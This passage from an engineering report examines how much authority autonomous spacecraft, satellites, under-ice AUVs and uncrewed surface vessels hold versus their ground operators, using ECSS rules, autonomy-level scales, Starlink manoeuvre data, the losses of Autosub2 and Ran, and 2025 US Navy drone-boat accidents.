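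| Force a forbidden change of mode | The craft blocks such changes by itself, but the ground can force any of them | 5.6.1h–i |
| Override an attitude correction calculated on board | The ground's value stays in force until the ground re-enables the onboard calculation | 5.9.4g |
| Trigger a mission-critical function | At least two separate command actions, such as "arm" and then "execute" | 5.5.2b |

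The power to switch functions off is very broad. In fault protection, it covers everything except passive hardware that nobody can override, such as a fuse.

ECSS defines a "critical telecommand" as one that activates a function that could permanently degrade the mission if it runs incorrectly or at the wrong time. The standard requires two actions for such a command. It also forbids any design in which a command at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration could cause the loss of the mission. No command may permanently remove the spacecraft's ability to receive commands. If a critical telecommand loads data into a hardware register, a separate command must put the data to use, so that operators can check it first.

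Some of these requirements would have helped in the losses described earlier. Operators must be able to change onboard parameters with dedicated commands instead of general memory loads, which would have prevented the wrong addresses on Mars Global Surveyor. Hitomi's operators could have used the override for attitude corrections to replace the false rotation estimate, if anyone had noticed the error. Operators must also be able to store software patches in memory that survives a restart and apply them as the computer starts. Beresheet's corrections were in working memory, so each reboot erased them.

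The requirements offer less protection against deliberate decisions that turn out to be wrong. SOHO's operators meant to switch off the gyroscope and leave the roll detector disabled. A two-step command protects against a slip, but operators who are confident in a mistaken diagnosis will send both steps. Hitomi's thruster settings would also have passed the rule about wrong times and configurations, because the error was in the values.

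The craft controls its entry into safe mode, and once entry starts, only high-priority hardware commands may interrupt it. Operators on the ground must control recovery, though after they start it, the craft must complete the return to normal by itself.

ECSS also forbids designs in which a planned operation requires operators to disable safe mode, even during critical events. LADEE's team did roughly the opposite when it set most fault responses to "report only" for the braking burn. ECSS instead requires that the craft be able to go, on command, directly from safe mode to a mode in which it can fire its engine. That could work at the Moon. At Saturn, the command to resume would arrive more than an hour after the craft entered safe mode, so a mission there would have good grounds to drop the rule or have the craft resume on its own.

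The standard deals with delay by requiring each mission to set its own values, including the shortest time, in hours, that the ground can be given to react. This time is set separately for critical and non-critical phases. Deep-space craft should be able to survive in safe mode for at least ten days plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link. The craft must also have a command-loss timer whose limit the ground can change.

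The revision also narrowed the definition of mission loss. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2008) included any state in which operators on the ground could no longer control the spacecraft. The current definition covers only a spacecraft that can no longer achieve its goals, so a working probe that has stopped accepting commands might not count as lost.

### Levels based on approval

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (2025), Daniel Baker of the company BlueHalo and Sean Phillips of the US Air Force Research Laboratory propose a scale that depends more on who makes the decision. It has six levels, from 0 to 5, to match the scales for cars and aircraft.

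A Level 0 craft can put itself into safe mode but otherwise does only what the ground commands. At Level 1 it also reports its assessment of its situation, and at Level 2 it forecasts risks and suggests remedies, which operators must start. From Level 3 the craft may act on its own plans for faults and risks without ground approval, but it still needs approval for plans that affect the whole mission. At Level 4 it carries out those plans without approval too and reports afterwards. At Level 5 it also sets the mission's parameters, and the ground monitors it occasionally.

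Existing spacecraft do not fit this scale well. Cassini's fault protection could swap radios and close valves without operators' approval, which is more than Level 0 allows. Levels 1 and 2 add analysis but almost no freedom to act, and Level 3 assumes a craft that forecasts risks and devises plans, which Cassini's preset responses did not do. Fault protection has acted without approval for decades, so spacecraft can be allowed to act alone with simpler capabilities than the scale suggests.

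*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) extends the scale to groups of spacecraft and to ground systems. A ground system at Level 3 may act on its own plans for faults and risks without human approval. A Level 2 spacecraft could therefore submit a remedy to a ground computer allowed to accept it, so "ground approval" need not involve a person. Baker and Phillips give quicker software testing as a reason to introduce autonomy on the ground first.

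Neither paper's levels include the power to reverse an action. Baker and Phillips expect the scale to be useful for public relations and for explaining satellites to lawmakers, but acknowledge that it gives designers little help.

### A proposal for satellites that manoeuvre near others

*Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, a 2026 article in The Space Review, is about military satellites that approach or evade other spacecraft. It proposes that the US Space Force specify in advance which decisions a satellite may make, the legal basis for those decisions, and who is accountable for them.

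Under the plan, the Space Force would write into its doctrine the thresholds beyond which a satellite may decide alone, and assign responsibility for wrong decisions within the chain of command. Space Futures Command, which is designing the future force, would require locks and constraints in the hardware. Satellites would also keep a tamper-proof record of every autonomous decision for commanders to audit once contact returned. Satellites could act alone in defined emergencies, but commanders would keep strategic authority and responsibility for the result.

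The article bases its 2027 deadline on reports that in-orbit refuelling and autonomous manoeuvring should move from demonstrations to operational missions by then. It also warns that adding controls to finished satellites could fail technically and would be a security risk. These are reasons to decide early, but no legal duty begins in 2027. The article does not settle the hardest details, including what the thresholds should be and how to recall a manoeuvre after it starts. Commanders could change a threshold after an audit, but this would not reverse an approach that another country has already taken as an attack.

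Hardware locks are also harder to correct than software. ECSS requires that operators be able to update every parameter used in autonomous operations. A satellite could have a hardware limit on the most dangerous actions and adjustable thresholds below it.

The argument for onboard authority opens with an early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit that has seconds to escape an approaching spacecraft. The Space Review blames a "massive light-time delay" for the ground's inability to respond. The distance is about 35,800 km for a station directly below, so a signal takes

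**35,800 km ÷ 300,000 km/s ≈ 0.12 seconds**

A warning and a reply together take about a quarter of a second to travel. Nearly all the delay comes from waiting for contact and from the steps the article lists: seeing the threat, analysing its path and getting approval. Commanders can shorten those steps by delegating the decision to a duty officer or a computer on the ground, but neither would shorten the hours that signals take to travel to and from a probe near Neptune.

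A last-second dodge might not work. If the satellite's thrusters could accelerate it at 1 cm per second squared, it would move only half a metre in ten seconds. It would need to start moving much earlier to escape, when people might still have time to decide. The case for onboard authority is stronger for fast countermeasures, and strongest when an enemy jams the link, which the article also covers, because the wait for contact then has no known limit.

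### Starlink's automatic manoeuvres

SpaceX's Starlink satellites already avoid collisions without a person approving each manoeuvre. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that its first-generation satellites made 65,137 manoeuvres and its second generation made 142,015 between December 2025 and May 2026. The total of 207,152 is about one every 76 seconds.

A Starlink satellite moves when the estimated chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. SpaceX says the industry standard is 1 in 10,000. Starlink satellites made 148,696 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, a Space.com article. Part of the longer-term growth in maneuvers came from SpaceX's earlier decision to lower its threshold, as de Selding noted in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance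 maneuvers between December and May*.

Human approval would be expensive but possible. If each decision took five minutes, SpaceX would need about four people on duty at all times. They would judge tiny probabilities from the same predictions as the software, so they would probably add little. An operator that can decide quickly can also wait for better data, which can prevent unnecessary manoeuvres. Nathan Benz, who managed a NASA project on coordinating satellites with Starlink, said missions that plan days ahead occasionally move when waiting would have shown they didn't need to.

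According to an older SpaceNews article, Starlink satellites maneuver 12 hours before the closest approach. That leaves time for a small correction to take effect, since a change in speed of 1 cm per second shifts a satellite by roughly 1.3 km along its orbit in 12 hours. It also leaves time to compensate for the first burn with a second, although the propellant used in both cannot be recovered.

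Other satellite owners can influence Starlink by sharing their planned trajectories and through a contact point staffed around the clock, but SpaceX mentions no veto. For satellites that pass through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX usually agrees to divide responsibility by time. The other owner may move early, and SpaceX takes over closer to the encounter if the risk remains. This keeps both satellites from dodging at once and undoing each other's manoeuvres. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months.

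These agreements are voluntary. Satcat's *Rules of the Road*, the guidance for a platform where satellite operators coordinate, contains responsibility categories that are only advisory. Coordination also fails when owners don't share their plans. SpaceX complains of missing contact details, poor trajectory data and late manoeuvres that nobody had a chance to check. The need for checks also limits late changes to a Starlink manoeuvre, because a revised path must be screened again against everyone else's. The US military screens only every eight hours, though Starlink's *Space Safety Platform Documentation* describes a faster service.

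SpaceX does not explain in its account of collision avoidance how its operators would cancel a manoeuvre the system had planned. Their clearest power is to change the threshold for manoeuvring, which affects thousands of later decisions. A lower threshold leaves less risk but uses more propellant on encounters that would have been harmless. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs a space safety association, told Space.com that satellites are often "dodging ghosts".

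Hugh Lewis of the University of Birmingham warned in the same article that small remaining risks add up. If each manoeuvre left a one-in-a-million chance of collision, the chance of at least one collision over a million manoeuvres would be about 63%. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. His one-in-a-million figure is higher than SpaceX's current threshold, so it may be too pessimistic. If each manoeuvre left a 3-in-10-million chance, the chance of at least one collision would be about 26%. Someone reviewing manoeuvres one at a time would miss this cumulative risk, because each manoeuvre would look safe.

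### What a level number leaves out

Starlink satellites and DART both steered without waiting for approval, so a scale based on approval puts them in the same category. However, a Starlink satellite can usually compensate for a mistaken manoeuvre with another burn, while DART's impact was irreversible.

A low level can be just as misleading about how much power the ground has. Voyager 1 mostly follows commands from Earth, and its operators may override almost anything it does, but they don't see the result until two days after they send a command. The operators of a geosynchronous satellite could have the same formal power and use it within seconds, if they were watching and had permission.

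One spacecraft can also need several autonomy levels. NEAR followed stored plans in routine work, which would make it E2, but its fault responses fired the thrusters thousands of times without operator approval. The ECSS levels cover only routine operations, and the standard treats fault management separately.

The standard already calls for a list of mission-critical functions and the ground's minimum response time. Designers could use the two together to find the functions in which the ground could not correct a mistake in time. For those functions, either the craft needs its own way to stop, or operators must complete their checks before the function starts.

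## Autosub and Ran: underwater vehicles beneath ice shelves

Operators of a vehicle under an Antarctic ice shelf have to complete nearly all their checks before it goes in. An ice shelf is the floating edge of a continental ice sheet, typically 180 m thick at its seaward end. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) survey the water beneath it on battery power, following a stored mission with no cable to a ship. British researchers lost the AUV Autosub2 in 2005, and Swedish researchers lost Ran in 2024.

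### Out of contact, with no surface to reach

Sea water absorbs radio so strongly that a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound. Sound is slow and carries little data, but the main difficulty under ice is its limited range. *JR097 Cruise Report* (Nicholls) gives about 3 km as the normal limit for tracking Autosub2. The ship could detect the vehicle's emergency beacon much further away, once at 26 km, but the beacon only chirped at fixed intervals. *Autonomous underwater vehicle exploration of the ocean cavity* (Jenkins, Dutrieux and colleagues, 2012) reports that Autosub2's successor, Autosub3, lost all contact once it was more than 5 km under the ice. Beyond that range, the operators' wait for contact, *w*, lasts until the vehicle comes out from under the ice.

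In open water, an AUV in trouble can usually stop and float up. Marine Technology News' *Exploring Under The Ice (& Keeping your AUV in one piece)* describes the common design, a slightly buoyant vehicle that can drop emergency weights to rise faster. At the surface, it can radio its position, and a crew can collect it.

Autosub2 benefited from this on a test dive on 11 February 2005. Someone had loaded the wrong version of the mission script, and the vehicle headed north as soon as it dived. A time limit on its holding pattern prevented serious trouble, and it surfaced an hour later.

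A vehicle that floats up under an ice shelf comes to rest against the ice. *Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembanis, 2008) puts the chance of recovering it at almost zero. A cable-controlled vehicle might reach it if it is within a few hundred metres of the ice front. Further in, a team could drill down to it with hot water, but this would be very expensive and the team would need to know its position accurately.

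### Autosub2 under the Fimbul ice shelf

Autosub2's operators, from Southampton, had planned to work further south, but sea ice made them divert to the Fimbul ice shelf. On 13 February the vehicle travelled 25 km under the shelf and returned. Before it went in, it circled in open water while the team checked its systems over the acoustic link. It left only when they sent a "start" command, and withholding that command was their last practical chance to keep it out.

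The team followed the same procedure on 16 February. The angle of a control surface at the stern looked slightly high, so they asked for the reading again and got a normal value. They sent "start" at 07:48, 15 minutes after the dive. When they stopped listening 40 minutes later, the vehicle was about 2 km under the ice and seemed to be working normally.

Six hours after the start, the ship returned and heard the beacon chirping every minute instead of every ten. The faster rate meant the beacon had dropped below the vehicle on its cable, as it does in an abort. The team listened from three places and located Autosub2 17.5 km from its starting point and less than 200 m from its planned track. Five days later it had not measurably moved.

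At the 6 km/h it had averaged in the earlier test, Autosub2 would have covered that distance in about three hours, so it had probably been stuck for about three hours when the ship came back. The operators would have found out sooner if they had listened continuously, but they had no command that could free it.

*Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* (Strutt, 2006) attributes the loss to a technical failure. The board of inquiry could not identify the failure because nobody could examine the vehicle. It judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. The beacon would drop after an abort command or if its release circuit lost power, so it could not be used to tell which had happened.

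The board also estimated where the fault had originated, giving manufacture or assembly a 52% probability, maintenance 25%, design 14%, operations 7% and external causes 1%. These figures are a group of experts' agreed judgement, so they are weak evidence about what failed on this vehicle, though a reasonable guide to what to inspect on the next one.

If an abort command did stop Autosub2, the vehicle may still have had enough power and control to return. In that case, the protective response would have caused most of the damage, as it did on NEAR. But the abort could also have followed a fault that would have stopped the vehicle anyway.

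The board accepted that the engineers had followed sound practices, but it said their lack of formal procedures for assessing reliability and technical risk was a major management weakness.

### A longer trial before each dive

*Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss* (Griffiths and Trembanis, 2007) reports that the inquiry's key recommendations included a risk management strategy and reliability analyses before any further campaign. The Southampton team ran trials and scientific missions with Autosub3 in open water from 2005 to 2008 and recorded 67 faults over about 2,200 km. They found bad joints in the wiring harnesses, the kind of defect the inquiry had warned about. They also redesigned an actuator that had flooded and left a control surface stuck.

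The trials showed that most of the risk came early in a mission. The more optimistic estimates in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) put the drop in the probability of surviving under an ice shelf at about 10 percentage points over the first 30 km and only 2 over the next 70 km. Griffiths, Millard and colleagues (2001) had also found that the original Autosub's failure rate fell with distance. If the vehicle covers those early kilometres in open water, the operators can still recover it when something breaks.

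Autosub3 went to Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. Each run under the ice began with five hours in open water, during which the operators could monitor its progress and send an abort signal. In 2005 they had allowed about 15 minutes for this. Once the vehicle was out of contact, the ship left to do other work and returned to the rendezvous at the programmed time.

On the fourth run under the ice, Autosub3 hit the roof of the cavity inside a crevasse, 55 km from open water. Its collision avoidance had failed, and the software ended the mission early. This time the vehicle worked its way out of the crevasse instead of stopping and floating, and it navigated back to the rendezvous with minor damage.

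After a repair and a test dive, Autosub3 made two more runs, bringing its total distance under the ice during the campaign to 510 km. McPhail, Furlong and colleagues (2009) recall in *Exploring beneath the PIG Ice Shelf with the Autosub3 AUV* that the team learned it was back from the last run when its range and bearing appeared on a laptop screen.

### Putting a number on the risk

Before the campaign, the director of the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton had to decide how much risk of losing Autosub3 was acceptable. Only two vehicles had dived under ice shelves before 2008, too few for anyone to calculate the risk from past losses. Both had disappeared, one on its first dive.

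Brito and colleagues therefore asked ten AUV specialists from outside the centre about 63 faults that Autosub3 had had. Most of them directly estimated how likely the vehicle was to be lost if a given fault occurred in a given environment. The analysts combined the answers with the distances at which the faults had occurred to produce a curve of survival against distance.

The estimated chance of losing the vehicle depended heavily on location. In June 2006, Autosub3 aborted a scientific mission in open water because its emergency release unit could not communicate with another onboard unit for 403 seconds. The vehicle survived, but the experts put the chance of loss from the same fault under an ice shelf at about 75%. For a fault in the June 2008 trials, the centre's own specialists estimated a 0.1% chance of loss in open water and 67% under an ice shelf.

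The experts fell into optimists and pessimists, so the analysts calculated a result for each group:

| Planned missions | Loss the director would accept | Estimated loss before precautions | Monitored distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three 60 km runs under the shelf | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| The same, with sea ice in front | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Three 60 km and three 120 km runs | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
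| The same, with sea ice in front | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The redesigned actuator and the monitored distance in the last column brought the estimates down to the director's limits.

After the collision, three specialists from the centre put the chance of losing the vehicle in such an accident at 58%. The analysts added this to the model and fitted a new curve, in which the probability of surviving *r* kilometres is

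**S(r) = exp[−(r ÷ 3,055)^0.5716]**

The estimated risk was 5% for each of the two remaining runs and 9% for the two combined, assuming 100 km under the ice and 48 km of monitoring. The director approved the runs.

That estimate looks too low. The monitoring was supposed to happen in open water, before the vehicle went under the ice, so the calculation should run from 48 km to 148 km. This gives about 8% per run and 15% for both. The curve gives 5% if the 48 monitored kilometres are counted as part of the 100, because 1 − S(100)/S(48) is about 0.05. The director had accepted 20% for a full set of missions and might still have approved both runs, but the decision would have been harder.

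The judgements behind the curve are also uncertain. The eight experts who answered the direct question gave average probabilities for faults under an ice shelf that ranged from 7% to 39%. The optimists' estimate for that environment came from only two people. Brito and colleagues acknowledge evidence that technical expertise does not reduce bias in probability estimates. They also told the experts about the two earlier losses, which was relevant but may have raised the estimates.

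The method also considers one known fault at a time, so it can miss combinations of faults and faults that have not occurred before. The successful campaign does little to validate the method, since a vehicle with a 20% risk of loss comes back four times out of five. In practice, the method was useful for comparing precautions, and the case for a long monitored run does not depend on the exact percentages.

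### Ran disappears without a signal

In 2022, Ran, a seven-metre AUV that belonged to the University of Gothenburg, spent 27 days surveying beneath the Dotson ice shelf. It travelled more than 1,000 km and reached up to 17 km into the cavity. The survey produced the first detailed maps of a glacier's underside, according to the University of Gothenburg's *A whole new view on glacier melting in Antarctica*. *Enabling Under-Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, 2026) reports that the British vehicle Autosub Long Range travelled over 40 km beneath the same shelf that year.

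Ran returned to Antarctica in January 2024 and completed several dives under Thwaites Glacier. On the expedition's last planned dive, it did not appear at its programmed rendezvous. The icebreaker Araon interrupted its journey home, and the team searched with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones but found nothing, according to *Underwater droid AUV Ran has gone missing under an Antarctic glacier* (2024).

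The International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration quotes the team as saying that Ran is very likely still deep under the Dotson ice shelf, although news headlines placed Ran's loss under Thwaites. The collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, which is probably a mistake, since the university had already announced it by 31 January in *Underwater unmanned vehicle missing under Doomsday Glacier* (2024).

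The university said something had gone wrong after a long journey under the ice but did not identify a cause. Autosub2's operators knew from its beacon where it was and that it had stopped close to its track. The searchers had no signal from Ran, so they could not tell whether it had lost power, lost its way or become trapped. It is therefore impossible to say whether different abort rules would have saved it.

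The maps from 2022 were safe because Ran had already brought the data back, but any measurements it stored on its last dive are lost. The University of Gothenburg still had its trained staff, launching equipment and spare parts. Insurance did not cover the whole cost of a replacement, and a large donation later helped to pay for one. The university's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* gives the delivery date for Ran II as the winter of 2026/2027.

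### An abort that leads out

Under an ice shelf, the nearest safe place is usually open water, and the vehicle has to travel there. Designers can use the same fault detectors as in open water but need different responses:

| Condition | Response in open water | Response under an ice shelf |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific instrument fails | Continue or surface | Continue if steering and power are unaffected |
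| Onboard units stop communicating | Surface after a time limit | Restart the connection, then head out |
| An obstacle blocks the route | Climb or turn away | Back off and retrace the track |
| The battery runs low | Surface | Leave early, by the route that needs less energy |
| Operators send "end mission" | Surface | Head out, and surface only in open water |
| Propulsion fails for good | Drop the weight | Save power for the beacon |

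An AUV under ice may be safer going back the way it came than taking a shorter path through unknown water, according to Marine Technology Magazine's (2020) account of a dive under Antarctica's Sørsdal glacier. Retracing its route works well under an ice shelf, where the ceiling moves slowly. Even Pine Island Glacier flows at only about 4 km a year, or 11 m a day. Drifting sea ice is less predictable. *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* (Pebody, 2008) describes how a deep ridge of ice drifted across Autosub2's planned route home in the Arctic in August 2004.

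A vehicle should not obey every acoustic command literally. Autosub2's operators ended one of its open-water tests with an acoustic "end mission" command. The same command could strand the vehicle just inside the ice front, where the link may still work. The software could instead treat it as an order to come back. Operators would then be unable to stop the vehicle where it is, but they would rarely want to do that under ice.

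Dropping the weight is irreversible, and the extra buoyancy could make it harder for a working vehicle to stay clear of the ice on its way out. JPL's rule that independent detections must agree before an irreversible action would suit this case. The vehicle could keep the weight locked until its estimated position was in open water and its upward-looking sonar detected no ice overhead. The position check needs a margin for drift, because Autosub2's estimate drifted by 400 m, or 0.8% of the distance travelled, on its successful mission. At that rate, the error would be nearly 1 km after 120 km.

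Designers also have to decide what happens to the weight if the power fails. A release that opens when it loses power makes sense in open water, because it works even if every other system has failed. Under ice, dropping the weight during a brief power cut could strand a vehicle that was about to recover, so the release should hold the weight long enough for the vehicle to restart.

A vehicle that turns back early may also find no ship at the rendezvous, so it needs instructions to wait there and enough battery to do so.

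### When turning back costs more than going on

Autosub2 and Autosub3 entered and left on the same side of the ice, so turning round early always shortened the trip. Deciding whether to turn back is harder on a route with an exit at each end. Suppose a vehicle must travel 120 km under the ice, and a ship can collect it at either end. It moves through the water at 1.7 m/s, Autosub3's speed, with a steady current of 0.3 m/s behind it. Its speed over the ground is then 2.0 m/s going forward and 1.4 m/s going back.

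If the vehicle uses power at a constant rate, the quicker way out is also the cheaper one. The two ways cost the same after *x* kilometres, where

**x ÷ 1.4 = (120 − x) ÷ 2.0, so x ≈ 49 km**

Beyond 49 km, turning back uses more energy than continuing, even though the entrance is closer until 60 km. After a fault at 55 km, for example, turning back takes 10.9 hours and continuing takes 9.0.

Autosub3 could travel about 400 km through the water on a full battery. At the 55 km point, going back would use 67 km of that range and going on would use 55 km. If a partial battery failure left 60 km of range there, the vehicle could escape only by going on. The worst place for a battery fault is the 49 km point, where either way out takes 60 km of range. The vehicle should therefore turn back before that point if its remaining range is likely to fall below 60 km plus a reserve.

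The software has to recalculate the break-even point when conditions change. If damage limits the vehicle to 1.0 m/s through the water, it takes longer to return against the current, so the break-even point moves from 49 km to 42 km.

The calculation also treats the water ahead as no more dangerous than the water the vehicle has already crossed safely. If planners count each hour in unexplored water as an hour and a half, the undamaged vehicle should turn back for any fault in the first 61 km, provided it has enough energy to reach the entrance.

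## Uncrewed surface vessels: lost links, late takeovers and the 2025 US Navy test accidents

A crew can usually reach an uncrewed boat that stops on the surface and tow it home, whereas a vehicle that stops under an ice shelf may never be recovered. Until the crew arrives, though, the boat lies in water that other vessels are using. Radio signals at the surface arrive almost at once, so most of the delay comes from the operator's divided attention, a link that may carry too little data to show what is happening, and the distance the boat covers before it stops.

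Usually, the onboard controller steers and avoids other traffic while people in a remote operations centre supervise and can override it. They can't override it if the link fails, and even with a perfect link they may take over too late.

### What a vessel does when the link fails

A vessel can detect a lost link with the equivalent of a spacecraft's command-loss timer, set to seconds instead of days. At 12 knots, a ship travels about 185 m before a 30-second timer expires. With a five-second timer, it would respond to brief dropouts too, and each response could be a sudden manoeuvre that nearby crews did not expect.

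When the timer runs out, the vessel may enter its fallback state. *RBAT Part 3* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker, 2024), a risk assessment method for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), distinguishes this from a degraded state, in which the vessel can safely continue normal operations under restrictions. For example, if the link becomes too slow for video but still carries positions and alarms, a lower speed limit might be enough.

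If the link fails completely, designers have five main options:

| Response | Advantage | Danger in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Other crews can predict the vessel's path | It may sail into busier water with nobody able to help |
| Slow down | The onboard controller has more time to react | The rudder loses force, and ships behind may close in |
| Hold position | The vessel stays where operators last saw it | It becomes an obstacle, and it needs power and a position fix to stay there |
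| Anchor | It can stay put without its engine | It can block a channel or damage a seabed cable, and deep water rules it out |
| Return | It goes back to where the link last worked | It may have to turn across or against the traffic |

The right response to a lost link depends on where the vessel is. In a narrow channel, it might do best to continue to open water and hold position there, provided its collision avoidance works without the operator. Operators can choose the response for each leg of a voyage before that leg begins. They also need a rule for when the link comes back. A "turn to starboard" command that has waited a minute in a buffer may cause a collision, so the vessel's controller should discard old commands and report its situation before it accepts new ones.

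Kvinnesland and colleagues require that the event that starts an emergency not impair the safeguard against it. A stop button ashore depends on the link to the vessel, so it can't count as protection against losing that link.

### A boat that was holding its position

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a research centre of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was operating a 16-foot uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie, about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan, with a pilot supervising from home. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*, the boat was in "hold mode" with its navigation cameras switched off when a 45-foot recreational boat ran over it at about 20 knots. The recreational boat's operator had minor injuries, and the $186,000 research boat was a total loss.

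The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the research boat was very hard to see. It rose one foot above the water in three-foot waves, and its fibreglass hull would have reflected little radar energy. The other boat's operator had both his radar and his AIS receiver off. AIS, the radio system vessels use to broadcast their positions, would have shown him the research boat, but the rules did not require a boat of that size to use it.

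At 20 knots a boat covers 100 m in about ten seconds. If the operator could first have noticed the hull at that distance, he had about ten seconds to recognise it and turn. The pilot ashore had no picture and no lookout, so could not have sounded a warning or tried to move the hull.

The Maritime Executive does not mention a lost link, but a boat that stopped because it had lost its link would be in much the same danger, and its pilot would be just as blind. Holding position is safe only if others can see the vessel and have room to go round it. The NTSB recommended a more visible design for this model. In *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, Schuler (2026) reported on 27 October that the NTSB had also asked the US Coast Guard for national standards on how easily others can perceive uncrewed vessels and how well those vessels avoid collisions.

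### How late is too late to take over

Suppose a small cargo ship is making 12 knots, or 6.2 metres a second, and needs 600 m to stop. Its sensors pick up a drifting boat 1,000 m ahead, and the onboard controller raises an alarm because it cannot classify the object. The operator can stop the ship in time only if braking begins within

**(1,000 m − 600 m) ÷ 6.2 m/s ≈ 65 seconds**

This is *H*, the moment when the harm becomes permanent, even though the collision itself would come later. Almost all of the 65 seconds is available to notice the alarm, understand it and act, and whether that is enough depends mostly on what the operator was doing before:

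| State of the operator | Time until braking starts | Distance needed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Already watching this ship | 20 s | 720 m |
| Watching another ship, but free to switch | 60 s | 970 m |
| Busy with another ship for two minutes first | 180 s | 1,710 m |

With these assumed times, an operator who is free to switch succeeds with 30 m to spare, while one who must finish another task first fails by about 700 m. The pattern doesn't depend on the assumed times.

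Turning usually takes less room than stopping, but the operator must know what lies on either side, and the ship covers some of the distance saved while they check. If the object is a boat approaching at 20 knots, the ship must detect it from much further away.

If the ship halves its speed to 6 knots, the same braking force stops it in a quarter of the distance, 150 m, and the operator has about 275 seconds before braking must begin. A ship could therefore slow down automatically whenever its operator is busy elsewhere, without waiting for a fault. Slowing down makes the voyage longer, and it does not prevent a faster vessel from running into the ship.

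### One operator for three ships

EMSA commissioned the classification company DNV GL to study this kind of shared supervision. In *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS*, Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud (2020) examined a hypothetical fleet of three identical maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS) with nobody aboard, on a route between Gothenburg in Sweden and Frederikshavn in Denmark. The ships navigate automatically, and one bridge operator and one engine operator ashore supervise all three and can take manual control.

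Industry experts spent two days identifying what could go wrong with each automated function and operator task. The analysts then used the resulting hazard list to build a fault tree. This is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event, here a failure to avoid a collision, and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

The main concern in the study was a failure that raises no alarm. If the software does not detect an object, it cannot warn the operator, who may be looking at one of the other two ships. Even when an alarm sounds, the operator may miss it among many other alarms, be busy with something more urgent or be out of the room.

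An operator who responds at once may still be unable to help, because people ashore see the vessel's surroundings largely through the same sensors as the software. As an illustration, suppose the software misses one object in 100 and the operator misses one in ten. If the two failures were independent, both would miss one object in 1,000. But if glare on the camera caused the software's failures, the operator might miss half of those objects too, and both would miss one in 200. This is why Øie and colleagues recommend several independent types of sensor, chosen partly for how well a person can interpret their output.

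Some failures concern the software's planning, not its detection. The operator then has little time and may not know what the ship has been doing for the past few minutes. Kvinnesland and colleagues define active supervision as continuous watching by someone able to intervene at any stage, and they consider it useful when time is short because the supervisor already understands the situation. One person can hardly give that to three ships at once. If each ship needed the operator for 12 minutes in every hour, at random times, the chance that at least one of the other two already had the operator's attention when a ship called for help would be

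**1 − 0.8² = 36%**

Calls would probably overlap more often than that, because bad weather or heavy traffic would affect all three ships together.

To reduce the load, Øie and colleagues recommend closer supervision on the parts of a voyage where a ship is most likely to need it, strict limits on how many ships the operators may steer by hand at once, and another operator on call. They also say the engine operator should know enough to supervise navigation if the bridge operator is ill or occupied. A second workstation in another place, or a portable device, would let someone keep essential control if the main centre failed.

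If supervision breaks down completely, the ships should go into what the study calls a minimum risk condition, an older term for a fallback state. The study proposes that a blackout ashore should put the whole fleet into this condition, a critical event on one ship should do the same to the others, and the operators should have a single button to trigger it. This frees the operators to deal with the ship in trouble. It could also leave three ships stationary when only one is disabled, so the condition has to suit each ship's position at the time. A ship in a busy fairway may need to leave the fairway first.

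The study is a careful list of what could happen, based on expert judgement about ships that did not exist. It does not show how often operators would miss an alarm or how quickly they would understand an unfamiliar situation. Its general conclusion, that less reliable automation needs more supervision, is sound, but operators also get less practice at taking over when the automation fails less often.

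### Three US Navy tests in 2025

The US Navy had several of these problems with small, fast boats between May and July 2025. The Navy publicly gave a cause for one accident, but most of what is known about the causes of the other two incidents comes from documents and people that journalists consulted.

In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats did not accept their inputs and automatically idled. Law in Action's blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces part of a Wall Street Journal investigation into the test. The boats relied on Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software. They soon became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them to shore overnight, finishing at 9 a.m. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But in a follow-up report seen by the newspaper, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential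 for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration.

The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen boats idled. Anduril responded to the reporting in a blog post, saying, "We do fail … a lot".

Idling is a reasonable response for one boat that receives commands it cannot use, but when many boats run the same software, the same fault can stop them all at once. The operators could still stop the exercise, but they needed tow boats and a night's work to move the boats. A fleet-wide stop like the one in the EMSA study would have the same weakness if a false alarm triggered it.

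The next accident happened at 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, in Channel Islands Harbor, California. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson for the Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, who said a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on. The spokesperson did not say whether a person or a technical malfunction had produced it, and the organisation would not confirm the type of boat. Four unnamed people told Reuters that BlackSea Technologies had built the boat.

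Nobody could have relied on an override here. If the towed boat was 15 m behind and gained on the support boat at 1 metre per second squared, it drew level after

**√(2 × 15 m ÷ 1 m/s²) ≈ 5.5 seconds**

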